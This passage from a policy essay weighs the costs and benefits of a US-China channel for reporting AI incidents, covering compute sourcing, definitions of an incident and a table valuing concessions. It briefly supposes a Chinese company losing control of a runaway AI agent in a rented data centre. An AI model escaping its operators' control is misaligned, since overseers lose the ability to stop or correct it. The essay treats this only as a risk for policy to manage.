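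An honest incident report could help contain an accident but also expose where China gets its computing power. Suppose a Chinese company loses control of an agent running in a rented data centre in Malaysia. To get American help in shutting it down, Beijing would have to say where the agent was running, which might identify a supplier that the US Commerce Department wants to find. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented overseas data centres and another 7% from smuggled chips. On those figures, Beijing would be reluctant to discuss the source of almost two-fifths of the computing power on which a serious incident might occur.

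The model itself could also be embarrassing. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs of illicitly extracting capabilities from Claude, and a detailed report on a runaway Chinese model might give Anthropic more evidence. Washington could promise not to use alerts to enforce its export controls. That would make China more likely to report, but members of Congress who want stricter enforcement would probably object.

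Chinese officials would also have to accept a definition of an incident. China says it is not pursuing a general superintelligence and prefers specialised AI spread across its industries. A definition based on a model's power would apply mainly to American laboratories, whereas one based on harm would cover ordinary systems in Chinese factories and hospitals. If Washington wrote the definition, Beijing might have to report more failures than Washington reported to it, showing its rival where its technology is weakest.

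### What size of concession could a channel repay?

On the base figures, a channel that prevented a catastrophe every time someone answered would save $3 billion a year, so concessions worth $5 billion a year could never pay for themselves. A one-time concession of $5 billion could. At 20% effectiveness, though, repayment would take more than two presidential terms, because the channel would save $600 million a year, or $580 million after running costs.

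A concession should also get credit only for what it changes. It adds nothing if Beijing would have joined the channel anyway. If the concession raises the answer rate from 30% to 40%, it is worth $200 million a year, assuming the same effectiveness.

These results depend heavily on the assumed loss of $1 trillion.

| Loss from a catastrophe | Most a perfect channel could save in a year | Effectiveness needed to repay $20 million a year | Effectiveness needed to repay $5 billion a year |
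|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $300 million | 6.7% | Impossible |
| $1 trillion | $3 billion | 0.7% | Impossible |
| $10 trillion | $30 billion | 0.07% | 17% |
| $100 trillion | $300 billion | 0.007% | 1.7% |

The last loss is somewhat less than the world economy produces in a year. The formula gives absurd answers for human extinction, which some people fear AI could cause. At $10 million a life, roughly the value American agencies use to judge safety rules, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion. A perfect channel would then be worth $240 trillion a year, about twice what the world produces. The benefit grows in proportion to the loss, so a large enough loss can justify almost any premium, even for a channel that hardly ever works.

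One mistake in that reasoning is keeping the other figures fixed. The bottom row of the table assumes that a $100 trillion catastrophe is as likely as a $1 trillion one, but larger catastrophes are presumably rarer. If a loss ten times as large is a tenth as likely, a perfect channel could still save at most $3 billion a year.

The reasoning also treats the premium as money, although a concession can itself increase the danger. In the base figures, the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year without a channel and 0.94% with one that is 20% effective. Suppose Washington delayed chip limits to obtain the channel, and the extra chips helped a careless Chinese laboratory build more dangerous agents. If this raised the underlying chance from 1% to more than about 1.06%, both countries would be less safe than without the deal. This holds whether the catastrophe would cost a trillion dollars or kill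 everyone, because the loss is the same on both sides of the comparison.
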